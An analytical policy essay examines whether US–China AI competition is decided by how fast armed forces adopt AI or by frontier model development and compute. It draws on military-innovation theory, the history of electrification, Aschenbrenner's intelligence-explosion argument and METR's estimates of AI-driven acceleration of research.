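# Does decisive AI competition run through armed forces, or through frontier developers and compute?

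## The question and the steps from computer chips to military power

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) because they expect it to add to national wealth and military strength. The United States and China are the main rivals. Unlike nuclear weapons, which state programs developed, the strongest AI systems come from private companies that sell them to the public, and armed forces are one customer among many.

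Armed forces are usually slow to buy new technology because of budget rules, security reviews, habit and rivalry between services. The question is whether slow military adoption of AI also slows the competition that matters, or whether that competition takes place in company laboratories and data centers, where slow procurement doesn't delay it. A government that thinks armies are the bottleneck would spend on procurement and training, while one that thinks the contest happens in data centers would worry about chips, electricity and the few companies that train the largest models.

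The US government has not really chosen between the two answers. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, declared that "speed wins" in military AI and told its leaders to manage adoption rates as "decisive variables". But in the same memo its secretary, Pete Hegseth, also listed computing power, model innovation and capital markets, which armed forces do not supply, among America's core advantages.

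### Who builds and who buys

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time, a definition nearly the same as the one used by the research institute RAND. In late 2026 the leading frontier developers are American: Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, competes with them. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek trail by some months, but they publish many of their models as open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main public library for such models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from the British defense institute RUSI. Defense departments mostly buy general models and no longer try to build their own. In September 2026 the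 Pentagon official James Mazol told a conference that about 80,000 people in the US department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, on "homebrew" models from military laboratories. By that month, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used commercial frontier models through a Pentagon portal named GenAI.mil, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026).

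### Seven links

Several steps lie between a data center and the outcome of a war, and different people control each of them.

1. Compute: the chips, data centers and electric power that developers use to train and run models.
2. Trained model: the finished system, which a developer may release, sell or keep to itself.
3. State access: a government's practical ability to use that model, through a contract, a legal order or a free download.
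4. Integration into military systems: engineers install the model on military networks and connect it to the data and software that units work with.
5. Changed doctrine and training: commanders revise how their units plan and fight, and people learn what the model does well and where it fails.
6. Battlefield effect: the force finds targets, moves supplies or survives attack better than it would have without the model.
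7. Political result: an opponent backs down, loses territory or decides against attacking in the first place.

Analysts disagree about how capable the trained model can become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. The RAND researchers Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, define it as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and they expect leading AI companies to reach it, if anyone does. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, borrows the phrase "a nation of geniuses in a data center" for AI that can do whatever a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection. Someone working only through a laptop cannot assemble a missile, so Lavelle argues that once intelligence becomes abundant, the scarce things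 will be laboratories, test ranges, factories and the networks that carry data back from the front. This argument holds as long as machines remain much worse at factory work than at thinking.

Lavelle's essay also shows that information flows backwards along the chain, which a list of seven links leaves out. In the Second World War, pilots of the P-51 Mustang reported poor range and performance at altitude, and engineers responded by fitting the Merlin engine. An AI model that receives no such reports from the field will produce designs for the wrong problem, however capable it is.

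An army needs chips to run a model, just as a developer needs them to train it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that the department would find a shortage of compute hard to overcome and would have to match the size of its models to its tasks. Joshua Marcuse goes further in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Marcuse expects any edge in model performance to be short-lived and the lasting contest to be over energy, chips and data centers, and urges the Pentagon to move its AI work from government-only data centers toward commercial ones. Marcuse works for Google, which sells that infrastructure, so the recommendation warrants some skepticism, though Stanley describes the same shortage and has no such interest.

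State access is a separate step because a government does not automatically control a model that a company has trained on its soil. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model onto the Pentagon's classified networks. It later insisted on contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes". The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, and by September 2026 it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other vendors' models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It is unclear how much the armed forces lost by switching. In May, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that people across the federal government widely considered Anthropic's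 tools better than its competitors'. But in September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the migration, told reporters that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better".

Governments can also cut off others' access to models. According to RUSI, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both for every customer to comply. This kind of control does not work on open-weight models. US Cyber Command's chief AI officer said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command is building its systems so that operators can switch to a model of any origin, even an open-source one "made-in-China".

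Military vocabulary distinguishes integration from doctrine, which are easy to confuse. Fielding means giving units a system in a form they can use in operations. Adoption also includes the changes in training, doctrine and organization that make the system useful. Hegseth's memo makes the same distinction by calling for an "AI-first" force to redesign its workflows and tactics as though AI had existed when people first wrote them, rather than add AI to the old ones.

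Outsiders can count fielding fairly easily, but adoption is harder to see. Mazol estimated that about half a million of the 1.7 million people who have used GenAI.mil use it nearly every day, but that is weak evidence of how much their work has changed. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription produces as much as four hours on government systems, which the official said lack a programming interface, agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps) and a link to the office inbox. This is one person's guess, and CNAS counts 100,000 agents that other staff have built on the same portal, so people evidently mean different things by "agent". Still, all the obstacles the official listed are problems of integration rather than model quality.

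Some uses of AI skip the later steps between computer chips and military power, such as changing how combat units fight. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, for researchers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 despite the administration's ban, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

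### Where the bottleneck might lie

A lead in models becomes a military lead only if the armed forces adopt the models soon enough. Suppose developers in country A reach some capability L months before developers in country B, and the two countries' armed forces then need a and b months to adopt it. Counting from the day of A's breakthrough, A's forces are ready after a months and B's after L + b months, so A's are ready first only if a < L + b. With a six-month lead, A's forces are still ready first if they take less than six months longer than B's to adopt the capability. Any delay common to both forces cancels out, so the result depends only on L and the difference between a and b.

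The sum treats L as fixed, but much of the disagreement is about whether it is. If B can copy or download A's model, L shrinks toward zero and the order depends on the armies' delays. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, L may grow until no plausible difference between those delays could offset it.

Four views of the competition put the bottleneck in different places:

- Those who think adoption decides place it at integration and, above all, at doctrine and training, because they see AI as a general-purpose technology, one with many uses across an economy, such as electricity, whose effects depend on how widely it spreads.
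- Those who think frontier development decides place it at compute and the trained model, on the ground that a capable enough AI would help its owner through all the later steps.
- Those who think AI leadership becomes power without passing through armies place it at compute and access, since whoever controls these can gain through trade, cyber operations and other countries' dependence.
- Those who think no AI lead is decisive between great powers place it at the last link, where nuclear arsenals and countermeasures can keep a battlefield advantage from settling anything.

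### From public release to a classified network

Suppose a US developer releases a new model this morning. Anyone with an account can use it by lunchtime, but a staff officer cannot use it on SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information, because that network has no connection to the developer's public servers.

The Pentagon and the developer first need a contract. Someone must then install the model in a cloud that meets Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security standard for secret data. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* says this requires dedicated machines in a facility approved for classified work, physical separation from all non-government customers, a connection only to SIPRNet, and citizenship rules for staff. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which sets the security requirements for military clouds, must authorize the service. Even for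 sensitive unclassified work, the NSA tests each new installation for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out, according to a former defense official in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The department must also find compute inside the secure environment, load the data the model will use, and keep track of what each user is allowed to see.

The time this takes varies widely. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would join the GenAI.mil portal (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and it went live on August 31, for unclassified work only. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the Pentagon on the same day, May 19. The most likely explanation is that Google was upgrading a product already in place, since Gemini had been on GenAI.mil from the portal's opening in December 2025, while OpenAI was adding a new one. In September,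 Mazol still described GenAI.mil's expansion to secret networks as a future step, but some classified users already had frontier models through Maven, an intelligence and targeting system from the contractor Palantir.

Even where a classified system already hosts one model, operators need time to adjust to a replacement. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir described the swap itself as simple. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said in the same article that operators who spent months learning which of Claude's answers needed a second look will keep checking for Claude's mistakes, while the new model makes different ones.

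## The view that advantage goes to whoever adopts AI best

Scholars who study how armed forces adopt new weapons mostly expect the late steps of adoption, when forces integrate the technology and change their doctrine, to decide who gains from AI. They often cite the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so it treated the carrier's planes as spotters for the battleships. The Japanese and American navies, which had less invested in battleships, used the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own, and they overtook the British.

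### Cost and organizational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, built what he calls adoption-capacity theory around cases like this one. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that two variables govern how a new way of fighting spreads. The first is financial, and depends on what each unit of the hardware costs and whether a commercial market exists for the same technology. The second is how much an organization must change its recruitment, training and doctrine to use the innovation. Change is hardest when it disturbs what the organization regards as its main task, or the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

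The two variables favor different countries. High cost helps states that are already rich. In the dissertation behind the book, also titled *The diffusion of military power*, Horowitz argues that a need for large organizational change can handicap the richest states and shift power toward smaller, more nimble ones. Combining the variables gives four cases:

| Cost | Organizational change | Who adopts | Example |
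| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Little | Rich states adopt and pull further ahead | Nuclear weapons |
| High | Much | Very few adopt; the rest ally with the leader or look for a counter | Carrier warfare |
| Low | Much | Young or flexible organizations adopt, while established ones hold back | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Little | Nearly everyone adopts quickly, so nobody keeps an advantage | None of the book's cases |

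Aircraft carriers fit the theory well. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and most countries preferred to threaten carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The theory also covers non-state groups. Al-Qaeda took up suicide bombing, while the Provisional Irish Republican Army and the Basque group ETA, older organizations with established methods, did not.

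The organizational variable is harder to measure. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as a proxy for its flexibility, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objected that size would be a better one. If analysts can recognize a flexible organization only after it has adopted an innovation, the theory explains past cases better than it predicts which armed forces will do well with AI.

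### What the theory implies for AI

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI. He compared AI to the combustion engine or electricity rather than to a weapon, so each use has its own cost and requires its own organizational change. Project Maven, which began as a program to identify objects in drone video, was fairly easy for the Pentagon to accept because it threatened nobody's career. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously, might have competed with crewed aircraft. The US Navy declined to develop it into an armed, stealthy drone and bought a refueling drone to support crewed jets.

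The cost side is also mixed, because training a model takes a great deal of computing hardware, but the finished model is software, so anyone who obtains it can copy it. Horowitz therefore set out two scenarios. In one, the military uses of AI stay close to the commercial ones. Companies in many countries copy each other, first movers lose their advantage quickly, and the great powers differ in how well they design forces, training and plans around technology they all have. He compared this to Germany's defeat of France in 1940, when both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft. In the other, the important military uses have no civilian counterpart. One example might be an algorithm that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Rivals would find such systems hard to copy, so the first to adopt them would gain more, and a leading power that failed to adapt would lose more.

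In 2026 the first scenario looks closer to the truth, since the Pentagon has replaced its own models with commercial ones and anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. But training costs have also concentrated frontier development in a few companies, which Horowitz expected to help the rich get richer. He also assumed that narrow systems, each built for one task, would matter most to armed forces for the following two decades. That assumption has held up less well, since the models on GenAI.mil are general-purpose. Horowitz deliberately left the most general kind of AI almost entirely out of the article.

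### How electricity changed armed forces

If AI resembles electricity, electricity's effect on armies and navies is a useful precedent. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, found that hardly anyone had studied that effect. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, traced electricity in armed forces from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War, with some evidence from later decades. From this history they drew three features that they expect of any general-purpose technology.

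Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and electrically fired guns, but not the army-destroying rays that people in the 1890s expected. On the dreadnought, the new battleship of the period, electrical range finders and communications let officers aim all the heavy guns from one place, which made long-range fire practical.

Much of the benefit was indirect. Electric motors on individual machines allowed factories to mass-produce standardized goods, including weapons. American industry built more than 250,000 planes during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany together.

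The effects also came late. The practical dynamo dates from 1866, but even the early adopters did not use the main electrical innovations widely until just before the First World War, and radar arrived only in the 1940s. Only some of this delay was technical. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

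Horowitz suggested that commercially driven AI would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe disagree, arguing that buying one dynamo doesn't electrify an army and that the armed forces that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry. The US Army paid an electrician-sergeant $40 a month, while the companies it competed with for skilled people paid a civilian electrician about $100. It also ran its coastal forts on direct current while civilian industry moved to alternating current, and it adopted the civilian standard only when separate systems proved too expensive.

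They mainly compare Britain and Russia. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidized domestic firms, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few engineers, and its output of electricity per person reached Britain's 1910 level only in 1930. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Germany captured about 100,000 men in the battle.

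Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether poverty or officers' dislike of new technology explains Russia's poor record with electrification. Submarines appeared in the same years but had few uses outside war, and Russia did much better with them. It entered the war with 18 submarines and had launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 over the war. A small group of specialists could run a submarine fleet, whereas electrifying a whole army required skilled people in nearly every part of it. The comparison makes general backwardness a less likely explanation, but one pair of countries and a count of sunken merchant ships are thin support for a general law.

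If Ding and Dafoe are right, even a determined military cannot make this kind of change alone, and a country's supply of ordinary AI engineers matters more to its armed forces than a few top researchers. They also expect a general-purpose technology to reinforce the existing military balance when the strongest armed forces have the best links to civilian industry.

The timing they suggest for AI is more doubtful. They write that large military effects might not come until around the 2050s, assuming AI spreads at electricity's pace, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. But part of electricity's delay came from rebuilding factories and equipment, while a new AI model runs on computers that people already own. Resistance from senior officers seems more likely to delay AI as well.

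### Invention and diffusion in the economy

In the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding makes the broader claim about economic power that countries rise when a general-purpose technology spreads through their whole economy, wherever it was invented. Ding thinks the leading-sectors theory, which historians such as Paul Kennedy popularized, according to a review from the IMF (2024), misreads past industrial revolutions. That theory holds that countries rise by being first to adopt a disruptive technology and dominating the new industries around it.

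Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and semiconductors in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan's economy to overtake America's, but it never did. Japan's offices and factories were slower to adopt computers. Ding and Dafoe calculate that in 2000–05, decades after the first personal computers, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan.

To measure this difference, Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, split the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups. Indicators of innovation capacity include the quality of a country's three best universities and the research spending of its three top firms. Indicators of diffusion capacity include how closely businesses and universities work together. Ding then averaged each country's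 world rankings within each group:

| | Innovation capacity (average rank) | Diffusion capacity (average rank) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

China ranks nearly level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind it on diffusion. Ding calls this a diffusion deficit, and argues that observers overestimated the Soviet Union after the Second World War because they overlooked the same weakness. Other figures in the testimony are consistent with the ranking. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. In 2020–21, the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

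Averages of rankings are crude, and these numbers are old. In the same testimony, Ding repeated an earlier judgment that China trailed by "years, not months" in large language models; by late 2026 the gap was months. That judgment was about innovation, so its being wrong does not refute the diffusion measure, but it suggests caution about using 2020 data to rank the two countries today. AI also may not be a general-purpose technology. A roundtable in Asia Policy (2025) points out that Ding's argument depends on AI being one, and that Ding acknowledges how speculative technological forecasting is.

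In the testimony, Ding says that the claim is mainly about economic growth, and that a focus on who innovates first may be right for other routes to security, such as control over global supply chains and military power. Ding adds only that a military can be first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its branches. Ding's work on economies therefore gives limited support to the view that adoption decides military competition, which rests mostly on the electricity study and on Horowitz.

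### The reply to the AGI argument

Many people in Silicon Valley and Washington reject the comparison with electricity. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many in US policy circles came to believe after ChatGPT appeared that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. If so, being better at adopting ordinary software would hardly matter.

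Horowitz, who worked on emerging military capabilities in the Biden Pentagon, questioned two assumptions about AGI in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. The first is that a country either has AGI or doesn't, and that its capabilities jump on the day it gets it. AI might instead keep improving without any such day, partly because people tend to stop calling something AI once machines can do it. The second assumption is that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption, which the history of military innovation contradicts.

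Horowitz had already written in his 2018 article that AGI would work as a finish line only if being first locked in economic or military leadership, so that others either could not adopt the technology or gained little by adopting it later. He thought that unlikely.

The second point is stronger than the first. If each improvement makes the next one come faster, a lead can become decisive without any single moment of victory, so the leader could pull away even if AGI does not arrive suddenly. Horowitz left some room for this in the interview when he said it wasn't clear whether the security benefits of AI rise in proportion to how advanced it is.

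He worried that American companies might make the breakthroughs first while the US government lagged, held back by old bureaucracy, budget rules and the way presidents and Congress deal with each other. China, he said, might reach the same point later but "adopt the upside faster". Suppose Chinese developers match an American model after eight months, and China's armed forces then adopt it in ten months while America's take two years. China's forces would be ready 18 months after the American breakthrough, six months before America's.

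Horowitz offered this as a possibility and gave no figures for how fast the Chinese military adopts anything.

### Five races

Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre of RAND turned similar worries into a program for the US government in *The Real AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in July 2025. Their summary of the essay, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, lists at least five races with China. The first is to innovate, where the United States has a narrow lead. The second and third are to integrate AI into national security organizations and into the economy. The fourth is to supply the chips, data centers and standards that other countries use. They call the fifth a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid.

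Proponents of this view argue that being first may not prove decisive as frontier models become easier to get, and that victory will then depend on who uses the technology most effectively. In national security, they say, American agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy slowly, while China's policy of joining civilian and military industry gives it a structural advantage. In the economy, China leads the world in installing industrial robots and runs "dark factories" that need no workers on site.

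This is hard to reconcile with Ding's testimony, which lists industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt. Most of Ding's sources date from 2017 to 2021, which probably explains some of the conflict. A country can also install more robots than any other and still have many firms that use none. People who agree that adoption decides the competition can still disagree about who is winning it. Ding told the Senate to keep calm about China, while Kahl and Mitre describe the American position as far more precarious in every race but the first.

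They also recommend strict export controls on chips and better security at American laboratories, which implies that they see some value in a lead in frontier models. Kahl returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

### Could AI do the adopting?

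This history is an imperfect guide to AI because electricity could not install itself. A dynamo was useless until engineers rewired the ship and officers learned new drills. A capable enough AI could write the software that connects it to military networks, draft the manuals, tutor the staff and test tactics in simulation. It would also supply the large number of skilled technical workers that Russia lacked in 1914. Ding and Dafoe explain differences between armed forces largely by access to such workers, so an AI that could do their jobs would undercut the theory's central claim. They mention that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act autonomously, but they don't work out what that would change.

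AI might also make existing forces matter less. If AI led to a reliable way to track submarines, a rival's submarine crews would be worth much less, however good their training and doctrine were.

Horowitz accepts part of this. He told ChinaTalk that if AGI means instant access to 10,000 Einsteins who never get tired, it will lead to many breakthroughs, such as materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, batteries good enough for laser weapons, and new ways to find submarines. But it is hard to predict when each of these will come, and somebody also has to turn each one into hardware, test it and put it into service.

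The officers who opposed naval radio did so because they understood well enough what it would do, so more technical skill would not have changed their minds. AI can shorten the engineering, but someone with authority still has to let it onto the network and decide whose job it will take over.

A government that felt threatened enough could reduce that obstacle by overruling its admirals or setting up a new force with no established elite to protect. Horowitz's theory implies that a new force would adopt AI faster than the old services. It would still need time, so how much the delay matters depends on how long the lead over rivals lasts. Kahl and Mitre put China's best models only months behind in 2025, and a slow bureaucracy can easily waste a lead that short. But their estimate describes a period when people still did most AI research, and the history of carriers and electricity is no guide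 to whether leads will stay that short once AI does much of the research.

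## The view that advantage goes to whoever builds the most capable AI first

People who hold this view expect AI to take over AI research, and they think a small lead could then grow until no rival's armed forces could make up for it. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) follows Bostrom in defining this as a technological or other advantage large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A country with the best drones in the world would not meet this definition, even if it won a regional war with them.

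### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The argument starts with AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. Their owner can run many copies at once, so research speeds up and produces better systems, which do the next round of research. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner expects it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field, and to billions of automated scientists and engineers.

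The owner then puts them to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than ten years. An army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles in a couple more, and then to stealth and precision weapons. Robots would take over factory work, and the leading economy might grow by tens of percent a year, so the leader would have more weapons as well as better ones.

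Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's advantage came from fairly ordinary technology, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

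But the coalition had owned and trained with most of these weapons for years. Horowitz and others who think adoption decides who gains the advantage could cite the same war, since it was fought between an army that had finished adopting the technology and one that had not. We can learn little from it about how quickly a lead in the laboratory becomes a battlefield advantage like the coalition's.

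Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might give the leader a decisive advantage before its army or anyone else deploys them widely. For example, they could hack a rival's armed forces and shut them down. He expects the advantage to hold even against a rival with nuclear weapons, which is the most disputed part of his argument.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, six months apart. If research runs at ten times its normal speed, the leader makes 0.5 × 10 = 5 years of ordinary progress in the six months the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. More generally, when research runs at s times its normal speed, a lead of L years equals s × L years of ordinary progress.

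Research would have to run at 40 to 60 times its normal speed to turn a six-month lead into a lead of 20 to 30 years, like the one in the Gulf War. For a two-year lead, 10 to 15 times normal speed would be enough.

But the follower is still only six months behind on the calendar, so slow adoption by the leader's army can still outweigh that lead. Faster research also puts a slow adopter further behind. At ten times the normal speed, an army that takes two years to adopt what its country's developers produce would be using technology 20 ordinary years behind their latest. Suppose America's developers lead by six months but its armed forces take a year longer than China's to adopt each advance. China's forces would then get each advance six months earlier at any speed of research, and at ten times the normal speed those six months would be worth five ordinary years of progress.

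So the view depends on more than fast research. AI might shorten the adoption delay, or the leader might act without its army, as in the hacking example. The calendar lead could also grow, but only if the follower moves through the same stages more slowly, most obviously because it has fewer chips. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters believe that any gap would keep widening once AI does the research. They are right about the gap in capability as long as research keeps accelerating, but that gap can widen without the follower falling more months behind.

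### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The best evidence about the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

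The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

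Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI).

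AI progress has also sped up for other reasons in the past. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement on three of four measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Those models relied on new training methods and used more compute per answer.

Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for dramatic acceleration at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company can meet the threshold by either observing that speed or expecting it. In its securities filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met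 the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. METR's staff suspected that the company had been slow to notice, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past its early warning threshold.

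Anthropic is selling shares, so it has a reason to talk up its progress. Its October filing presented AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and warned that the company would lose to rivals without it, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). METR's estimate deserves more weight than the company's statement because METR took no payment from Anthropic.

If AI doubles the speed of progress, a six-month lead is worth one year of ordinary progress. That is much smaller than the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, so the argument depends on the speed-up growing.

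### Compute and harder ideas

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if its models are improving twice as fast.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Suppose their labor and the compute for experiments matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labor × compute). With the same compute, labor must then rise by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. The easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that labor must actually rise by a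 factor of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

In July, METR (2026) published one researcher's estimate based on coding alone. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI now multiplies code output by eight, the researcher gets about 2.8 (√8) times as much done.

These formulas are crude, but they show why compute could hold back an intelligence explosion. In Cotra's version, researchers who work ten times as fast only double the rate of progress. For overall progress to be ten times as fast, algorithms would have to improve about 14 to 19 times as fast, which would take roughly 200 to 360 times as much labor, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Enough copies of a good AI researcher might supply that much labor, but both the copies and the experiments need chips to run on.

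Cotra is nevertheless alarmed. Better models speed up researchers more, those researchers produce better models sooner, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That outcome depends mostly on whether AI improves at research faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months. The evidence so far covers roughly one year of acceleration at one company, which is too little to show whether this will happen.

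### From a design to a weapon

Weapons also need testing and manufacture, which AI speeds up less than design. For example, a weapon might need four years of design and six years of testing and construction. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 years.

Large military projects are slow. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the US Navy began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take about ten years.

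Generous and colleagues see this slowness as a danger to the country that relies on such systems. Defense planners choose weapons that will serve for decades and assume that science will advance at a familiar pace. AI has already proved that assumption wrong in some fields. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins would have taken until the 2070s to become as accurate as the AI system AlphaFold if they had kept improving at their 1994–2016 rate. If AI found a new way to detect submarines, a rival could perhaps use it long before the US Navy could build a different kind of submarine.

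They expect the largest gains on problems where answers are easy to check, such as code-breaking or the design of explosive charges. Half a dozen mathematicians might need a year and about a million dollars to come up with one promising idea for breaking a code. AI systems could produce and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if nearly all of them failed, the attacker would need only one that worked. A code-breaking method can also be used as soon as it works, whereas a new material for tank armor still has to be made in quantity and tested under fire.

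This difference matters for the weapons that people expect from advanced AI. Amadori and colleagues compiled a list of possible capabilities from Aschenbrenner's essay and from *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* by Mitre and Predd of RAND:

- new weapons of mass destruction
- defenses against such weapons, good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence
- biological weapons
- cyberattacks that could disable a country's ability to retaliate
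- autonomous weapons, such as huge coordinated swarms of drones
- automated industry that can produce far more than a rival's
- "fog-of-war machines", which make information from the battlefield untrustworthy

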